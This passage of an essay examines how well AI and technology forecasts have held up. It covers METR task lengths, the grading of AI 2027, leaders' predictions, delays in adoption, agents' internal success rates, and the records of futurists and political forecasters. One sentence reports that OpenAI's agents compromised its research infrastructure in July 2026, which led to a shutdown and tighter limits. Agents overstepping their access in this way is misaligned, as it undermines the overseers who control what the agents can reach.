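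In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% task length that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That exceeded the public's median and was about twenty minutes short of the other two, with nearly eight months of the year left. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he judged that this was on track.

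The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. On average they expect an 80% task length of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Their median date for artificial general intelligence is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. None of these dates has arrived yet.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 that the 50% task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Since 2019 the task length had doubled a little less than twice a year, and continuing at that rate would have brought it to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped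 up recently.

On 5 March, Cotra (2026) abandoned her 24-hour forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. No model had yet exceeded 24 hours, but ten more months of progress would raise the time horizon to about 32 hours even if the doubling time went back to seven months, and to almost 70 hours if it was four months. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

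The measurement behind this was very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few long ones remained. METR thought 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. For many of the long tasks, METR had also guessed the human time instead of measuring it. Cotra therefore relied on the number of long tasks solved, and on reports of agents completing large, well-specified projects that would have taken people weeks or months, instead of taking the 12 hours literally.

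Cotra's case shows that future forecasts may be hard to score, because METR may be unable to write enough long tasks to tell whether an AI's task length has passed 100 hours. Cotra also doubts that task length is still a useful measure at that point, because people can split most projects that take months into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a much larger project piece by piece, and its task length would then have no clear upper limit.

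### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the few recent forecasts that mostly overestimated the pace of progress. It describes in detail how AI might progress until the end of 2027, when machines far more intelligent than people take over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February, they found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% using more data. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

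A pace of 65% means that a year of real progress matched about eight months of progress in the scenario. For example, if a score in the scenario rises from 40% to 60% in ten months, passing 52% after six, and the real score is 52% after ten months, the pace is 60%. Scoring by pace gives the forecast partial credit at that point, while scoring by date counts it as a miss whose size is unknown until the real score reaches 60%.

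If the pace stays constant, the time to each event stretches by a factor of 1 divided by the pace, which is about 1.5 at 65% and 1.3 at 75%. The delay in months grows with the horizon, so a forecast that looks nearly right about the first year can still be far off about the last. At 65%, an event predicted in the scenario for four months after publication would come two months late, while one predicted for the end of 2027 would come 17 months late, in the middle of 2029. At 75%, the later event would come in late 2028.

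The pace is unlikely to stay constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which in their model would delay the scenario's final stage by about another year. AI that speeds up AI research would have the opposite effect. More fundamentally, if coding tests leave out some of what programmers do, scores can advance at 75% of the expected pace without AI ever becoming able to replace programmers.

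The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are graded. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Progress on METR's 80% task length was at 66% of the pace in the graph the authors originally showed. That graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace their model should have produced. Progress on SWE-bench Verified clearly fell short, since the scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Like Brooks, the authors graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of their verdicts.

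A scenario can run too fast even if its authors' timelines were not too short. They had described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, which can come much earlier than their median, the date by which they gave an event a 50% chance. Their medians were moving earlier while they were grading the scenario as too fast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

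By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) now puts the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, yet Lifland's date for 90% probability is 2070 and Kokotajlo's is 2030.

### What company leaders predicted

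The heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions, and several have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September, marking four as missed. Three of those came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

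A hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about leaders in general, because the site collects the most prominent predictions. The verdicts are also debatable. Altman had said only that agents might join the workforce in 2025, and many programmers were using them by the end of that year. Still, the correct prediction was about a test with a fixed passing score, while the misses were about AI doing ordinary work or surpassing people at everything.

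Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. By his estimate, someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. An error of up to a year is small, but it gives a stretch factor of 1 to 3, and the upper end is not far below the factor of 4 for Simon and Newell's chess forecast. The leaders' errors seem small partly because their forecasts were short. Nobody can yet tell whether the same factor would apply to a promise for ten years ahead.

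The expert panel mostly forecast much slower progress than the leaders did in their statements about imminent superintelligence. On the questions whose forecast dates have passed, AI has usually progressed faster than the panel expected and more slowly than the leaders said it would.

Some outside optimists did better than either. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that came a year later. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy". Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, was also sceptical of AI but has since changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suspected that they were the wrong tool. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reported that AI held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus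 tournament and judged it close to the best human forecasters.

### One mistake or many?

The misses on mathematics, programming and task length are weaker evidence that forecasters are too cautious if the forecasts all depended on the same trend. Ten independent forecasts, each as likely to be too high as too low, would all be too low about once in 1,000 times, but the chance would be one in two if all ten depended on whether a single trend would continue.

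Several of the recent forecasts depended on whether AI progress, which sped up in 2024, would stay fast. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. For the same reason, Cotra raised her forecast only from just under 20 hours to 24. When Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward in April 2026, one of their main reasons was that new models had kept to the faster trend. They cut their estimates of the doubling time for METR task length from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

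The forecasters also read each other's work and sometimes answered the same surveys. Cotra, for example, came third among the 421 people who forecast the 2025 benchmarks. A stronger model also tends to raise scores on many tests at once. The forecasts of 2025 and early 2026 that were too low are therefore best counted as one shared mistake across several tests.

That mistake cannot explain the errors of 2022, because the faster trend had not begun. The researchers whom ChatGPT surprised within three months, and the experts and superforecasters in that year's tournament, had underestimated what language models would learn to do. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated progress on benchmarks, although they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. At least two surprises have therefore been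 in the same direction, which is some evidence that forecasters are too cautious about what AI can learn from data, but much less than the number of missed forecasts suggests.

Forecasters who knew about the mistake have not always avoided it. Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for the possibility that the trend had sped up, but she still had to revise her forecast seven weeks later.

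## Why wide use often comes later than a working system

Forecasters have often expected AI to succeed on tests later than it did, while expecting people to ride in driverless cars or own useful robots too soon. This is partly because much work remains after a successful demonstration. Engineers have to make the machine reliable in rare situations, employers have to fit it into existing jobs, and someone has to accept liability for its mistakes. A company then has to produce it in quantity and support its users, and the largest gains may not come until firms reorganise around it.

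### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, that chance rises to about 90%. To finish 99 jobs in 100, the machine must get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Each of these improvements requires eliminating nine-tenths of the remaining errors, which increasingly come from rare situations, such as the roadworks that Waymo's cars still mishandle.

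The same reasoning applies to METR task length. If an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work and completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it will complete 80% of tasks that take about three hours and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that the economically relevant success rate is often 99.999%, if people are that reliable at the same task.

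Real steps are seldom independent, however, because an AI can go back and fix mistakes it notices. If it fixes nine errors in ten, a 1% failure rate per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing the 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes long projects as a loop of dividing the work, trying a piece, and retrying or changing the plan. On this view, success depends more on how well the AI runs the loop than on the number of steps. Todd notes that many people therefore expect task lengths to grow faster than exponentially once AI can plan and correct its errors over several weeks.

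Failures may also cluster in a few difficult jobs, so that more of the other jobs are free of errors than the calculation implies. But an unnoticed early mistake can spoil later steps that would otherwise have been right, and some mistakes, such as a robot dropping a glass, can't be undone.

### Checking, approval and rules

A machine that sometimes fails can still save time if people can check its work quickly. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of the three-hour tasks a worker gives it, and the worker redoes the failures from scratch. If each check takes half an hour, the average task takes the worker 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours, a third less than without the AI. If each check takes an hour and a half, the average is three hours and the AI saves no time.

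Programmers can often check code by running tests, but mathematical arguments can take much longer to check. OpenAI released a large set of AI results in mathematics on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Employers also have to decide who approves the machine's work. The same article describes Anthropic's model Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken software pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix, which has to wait until the engineer can look at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues more generally that as automation advances, the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck. If agents did 80% of a project instantly, people would still need 20% of the original time for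 the rest, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

Accidents lead to further restrictions, as they did for Waymo on California's freeways. This happens with software too. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and restored it with tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

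### Does it take fifty years to reshape an economy?

*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, August 2026) describes these delays over a longer period. Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. A technology reshapes the economy only after more than 50 years of use at scale. Hype, the remaining time scale, can come and go much faster. Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse these time scales, for example by assuming customers will adopt a technology as quickly as the press took it up.

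Brooks's main hardware example is the self-driving car. He saw a talk about one driving near Munich in 1987, rode in one of Google's in 2012, and still considers today's fleets tiny. Expansion is slow partly because every new city needs more cars and staff, whereas a company can copy software at almost no cost. Sometimes wide use also depends on another technology becoming cheap. *Deployment at scale takes decades* traces a method that robots use for making maps to two papers from 1985, one of them by Brooks. The method became practical at large scale only when cheap graphics chips were available.

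Brooks's software example is less convincing. He measures to 2012, when Microsoft adopted Linux. That is 43 years after the operating system Unix appeared in 1969, or 21 years after its free relative Linux appeared in 1991. But Microsoft was a late adopter, since most new smartphones in 2012 already ran on Linux as part of Google's Android.

Adoption data support the idea that large economic effects take decades, but not that they always take 50 years. For electrification, one of Brooks's own cases, the economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after the first central power stations opened. By the early 1920s they provided slightly more than half. Manufacturing productivity then began to grow much faster, and David linked about half of the acceleration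 to electric motors. The acceleration came 40 years after the first power stations opened, but only about 20 years after motors began to spread quickly through factories.

David attributed the delay to the need to reorganise factories. At first, owners used a large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. But few owners wanted to scrap a usable building, so many waited until they needed a new one.

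Container shipping, which began in the United States in 1956, spread faster. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2016) reports that most countries adopted it between 1966 and 1983, and finds large increases in trade within 20 years of adoption. Brooks's figure is a better estimate of how long a technology takes to reach its last users than of how long it takes to have its first large effects. For example, only about one in ten American farms had mains electricity in the mid-1930s, more than half a century after the first power stations.

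Historical data suggest that these intervals have been getting shorter, though Brooks called this idea the "this time is different mistake" when a reader proposed it. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. This trend is a reason to doubt that a typical past interval will apply unchanged to AI, although the study measured adoption rather than economic effect.

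### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies should face fewer obstacles to using AI than most employers, since their staff build the tools. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google with the performance expected from benchmarks. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. He converted models' scores on the index to METR task lengths, then divided these by the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time inside each company.

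| Estimate of the 80% task length | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| From the index scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| For the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have under the scenario or the METR trend.

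OpenAI's data show why these figures are so low. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's, fitted to the October rates at the middle of these two bands, gives a 50% task length of just over two hours but an 80% task length of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

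Task length explains only some of the failures. If agents had a constant chance of failing in each hour, a 46% success rate would fall to 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's rate was 35%. The type of work also matters. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code to run models for users.

Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR measures human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and in 2025 it found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers on the same work. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about twofold to sevenfold.

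Naam also responds to critics who suggest that some of the tasks were impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, agents would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. Removing that many failures from OpenAI's figures would roughly double the 80% task length, to about half an hour. That increase matters, but it is far too small to explain the gap by itself.

METR's scale also has measurement error. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from two to 30 minutes. If OpenAI's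 and Google's tasks follow the same pattern, the internal figures of 12 and nine minutes are very imprecise, because a small change in the success rate could change them substantially within that range.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each of those two companies with benchmark estimates for its own models, but it might affect the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark results were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. However, METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

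In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) doubts METR's conclusion. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, yet the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher has almost levelled off while researchers' use of agents has soared. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day. More running time does not mean proportionally more research, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out about an earlier figure of 3.1.

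Naam is probably right that benchmark task lengths greatly overstate how much of a company's work agents can do without help, but his ratios exaggerate the gap in ability. His evidence on the rate of improvement is weaker. OpenAI's success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other within seven months, but the company warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The figures understate the improvement if researchers began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

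METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks to try to make its tests more like real research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's new results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI learns coding and mathematics partly through automatic checking, which is hard to provide for judgments like these.

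### Freelance projects, revenue and use

AI agents have also improved at work that a computer cannot mark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested them on real freelance projects, with people judging whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. The typical project had taken a professional more than ten hours. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

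That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months on paid work, as judged by people, but 59% of the projects still fall below a professional's standard. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already written instructions and gathered the files. A worker in a firm often has to find out what the task is, ask colleagues for information and deal with the consequences afterwards.

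AI revenue has also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

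Use has also grown faster than expected, though by less. Most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that Americans adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, but use elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

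These figures are hard to reconcile with a rule that software takes 20 years to spread. They are weaker evidence that AI has changed how most people work, because revenue can grow quickly when a few customers spend a lot. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, 100,000 outside customers would bring in $60 billion a year, even if hardly anyone else used AI.

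Combined revenue of $100 billion also equals only about a third of 1% of American GDP. Todd and most other forecasters on the panel expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there have been none. Marcus objects to extrapolating the growth, for example to $2 trillion for Anthropic in 2030. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby's early growth does not continue for life.

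### Software and physical machines

There is good reason to expect software to spread faster than physical machines. A company can send a better model to millions of existing computers in a day, but it has to build every robot. AI's physical skills also lag behind its software skills. METR (2026) estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's task length at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, when comparable models were handling software tasks that take hours.

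But there are large differences within each group. METR found that the tasks AI models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen than for METR's usual software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. Some physical machines, including robot vacuums and Amazon's warehouse robots, have spread widely.

The harm a mistake can cause explains many of these cases better than whether the machine is physical. A robot vacuum that misses a corner can clean it the next day, and a programmer can discard code that fails its tests. A driverless taxi that handles a construction zone wrongly can injure someone before anyone has time to correct it. By this reasoning, software that prescribes medicine or controls a power grid could spread slowly even though it costs almost nothing to copy. Physical machines must also be manufactured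 and maintained, so forecasts of their wide use can be too early for more reasons.

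## How the forecaster, the horizon and the wording affect the error

The size of a forecasting error also depends on who makes the forecast, how far ahead they look and how the question is worded. Studies separate these influences best when two groups answer the same question, or similar people answer two versions of it.

### Futurists and their graders

The futurist Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were accurate. According to his associate Peter Diamandis, this figure includes 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. In 2022 Dan Luu, a former Google engineer, graded the list that Diamandis had cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. Counting three borderline cases that Luu had left out as correct would raise this to 7 of 62, or 11%.

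Near misses explain little of the gap, since removing the 12 would lower Kurzweil's own figure only to 78%. Most of the gap comes from how generously each side read the predictions, and perhaps from which predictions they counted. For example, the list that Luu graded omits Kurzweil's correct prediction in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and it also omits several wrong ones.

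Luu blames many of Kurzweil's errors on his habit of extending exponential growth and rounding up the starting figures. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, it was actually rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The American rate would therefore have had to increase fivefold in a decade, rather than double as it would from Kurzweil's starting figure.

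Two other futurists did about as badly in Luu's audit. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book, and Patrick Dixon scored 10% on his 1998 book. By contrast, the programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% on nine predictions from 2004, and the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets.

Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes. This is plausible, but his comparison of futurists with Yegge and Caplan is weak evidence for it. He took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but picked Yegge and Caplan from memory, knowing that they had good records. Yegge also mostly forecast only five to ten years ahead. Caplan usually bets against other people's extreme claims, and someone can win every such bet without foreseeing any new machine.

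Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave a more favourable account in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. Arb used only their nonfiction, and the results below cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

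| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate leaving out the ambiguous group | Hit rate counting that group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The hit rates are therefore a better measure of whether the predicted events happened than of whether they happened on time.

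Arb's graders also rated the difficulty of each prediction. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, leaving out the ambiguous ones. But Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, so both did slightly better on difficult predictions than they did overall. The samples are small, and the ratings may be a poor measure of difficulty. The graders assigned them decades later, and the description of the highest rating included the word "prescient", which people seldom apply to a prediction that failed.

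### Opposite verdicts on the same predictions

Karnofsky considers the three writers' record "fine", and Luu thinks he is far too generous. They disagree partly about what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as correct a question about what computers might do to professional sport and a statement that computers "may well" be used to foster creativity. Luu would have excluded both because no outcome could have made them false. Luu also counts near misses as wrong, whereas Karnofsky leaves them out of his hit rates.

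Karnofsky and Luu also add up the same votes differently. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky reports that ratings of false or weakly false outnumbered true or weakly true by almost three to one, so about a quarter of the clear verdicts were favourable. Luu notes that only 12% of all the ratings were plain "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105, or about 3%, rounded to "true".

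Luu is right that pooling the votes is a mistake, because volunteers skipped many predictions, so those with more votes counted for more. But averaging each prediction's votes pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale. The 3% figure does not mean that the other 97% failed, since by Luu's method only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) were false, although 52% of the votes were for "false".

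Graders can disagree even when they use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of them matched predictions that Arb had graded, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb, after Spicer had adjusted its instructions to bring it closer to Arb's grading. The model found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run, so the denominator of a hit rate can also depend on the grader.

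Much of the dispute between Karnofsky and Luu comes from their asking different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether forecasts of this kind deserve any attention, and he needs only to show that a thoughtful person can get nearly half of a set of unobvious predictions right. Luu wants to know whether anyone should rely on the forecasts as written. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident, and he did not ask Arb to examine how sure the three writers were. The writers' record supports treating such predictions as possibilities worth investigating, but gives little support for stating them with confidence.

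### Experts and models on energy costs

Cost forecasts leave less room for argument because the outcome is a number. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts for six energy technologies against the technologies' actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from specialists whom researchers had asked for a range of likely costs, and the others came from models that extend past data. One type of model assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year (Moore's law), and another assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles (Wright's law). For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level.

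The models did better than the specialists, as numerical trends did in the audits by Fye and Mullins. The models' ranges, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so should have contained the actual cost about 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the specialists' ranges did. But according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the middle cost forecasts from both methods were too high for five of the six technologies, so both underestimated progress over horizons of ten years at most.

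Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors all come from one surprise, like the underestimates of AI benchmark scores in 2025. Such an error can grow quickly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future wind power costs to be half what specialists had predicted five years earlier.

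Incentives may make specialists too cautious. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that much. A company seeking investors has the opposite incentive, which may be one reason forecasts of driverless cars were too early while forecasts of cheap solar power were too late. Politics and opposition from established energy companies also slowed the spread of renewable power, even as it became cheaper.

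### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Kurzweil's predictions seem to show accuracy falling as the horizon lengthens. Karnofsky reports that volunteers judged Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 right about as often as wrong, but judged those for 2019 wrong nearly three times as often as right. However, the predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder. To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers have to ask the same question about several dates.

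*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts of this kind. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions secede. The table gives the forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change later happened. Nobody could have known that share at the time.

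| Question and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Nuclear weapons specialists' forecasts were still far more accurate than the base rate after 25 years. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. Specialists on borders were no more accurate than the others, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the base rate.

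The scores get worse with distance partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, so probabilities close to zero no longer score as well. A better test of foresight is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. Someone guessing would do so half the time. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists did so 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. The other forecasters' rate fell from 93% to 89%. On questions about borders, both groups' rates fell from 86% to about 75%.

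The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that nuclear weapons were more predictable than borders because a country needs certain known capabilities and motives to build them, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. In notes from 1997 that fit this explanation, one specialist judged that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about.

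The nuclear result is encouraging but rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%, so a war would have made the specialists look worse and could have changed the ranking.

These results suggest that a longer horizon reduces accuracy less when forecasters know which steps remain and can see who is taking them. Those conditions may hold for building more driverless taxis of a kind that already works, but they hold less well for machines that match human intelligence. Researchers in the 1960s had no list of the steps toward such machines and no earlier cases to study.

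People also tend to raise their probabilities too little as the horizon lengthens. If an event has a constant chance *f* in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 10% chance every five years therefore becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for the later dates than this formula implies. The formula assumes a constant risk, which a forecaster may have good reason to reject. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of reaching some level within five years, and only 20% within 25, must believe that the yearly chance will be lower after the first five years if AI has not reached that level by then.

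### What changing the question does

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions, so the differences in the answers below come from the wording rather than from who answered.

In one experiment, some researchers named the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others gave the probability that this would happen within a given number of years. In 2016 the first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. The second group's median probability for 40 years was 30%, but it should have been about 50% if the wording made no difference.

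The second group's median probabilities were 10% within 20 years and 30% within 40, but it did not name a year for 50%. If the yearly chance after year 40 stayed the same as between years 20 and 40, the probability would reach 50% after about 67 years, 27 years later than in the first group. The tendency to raise probabilities too little over long periods could explain some of this gap, though the surveys did not test that.

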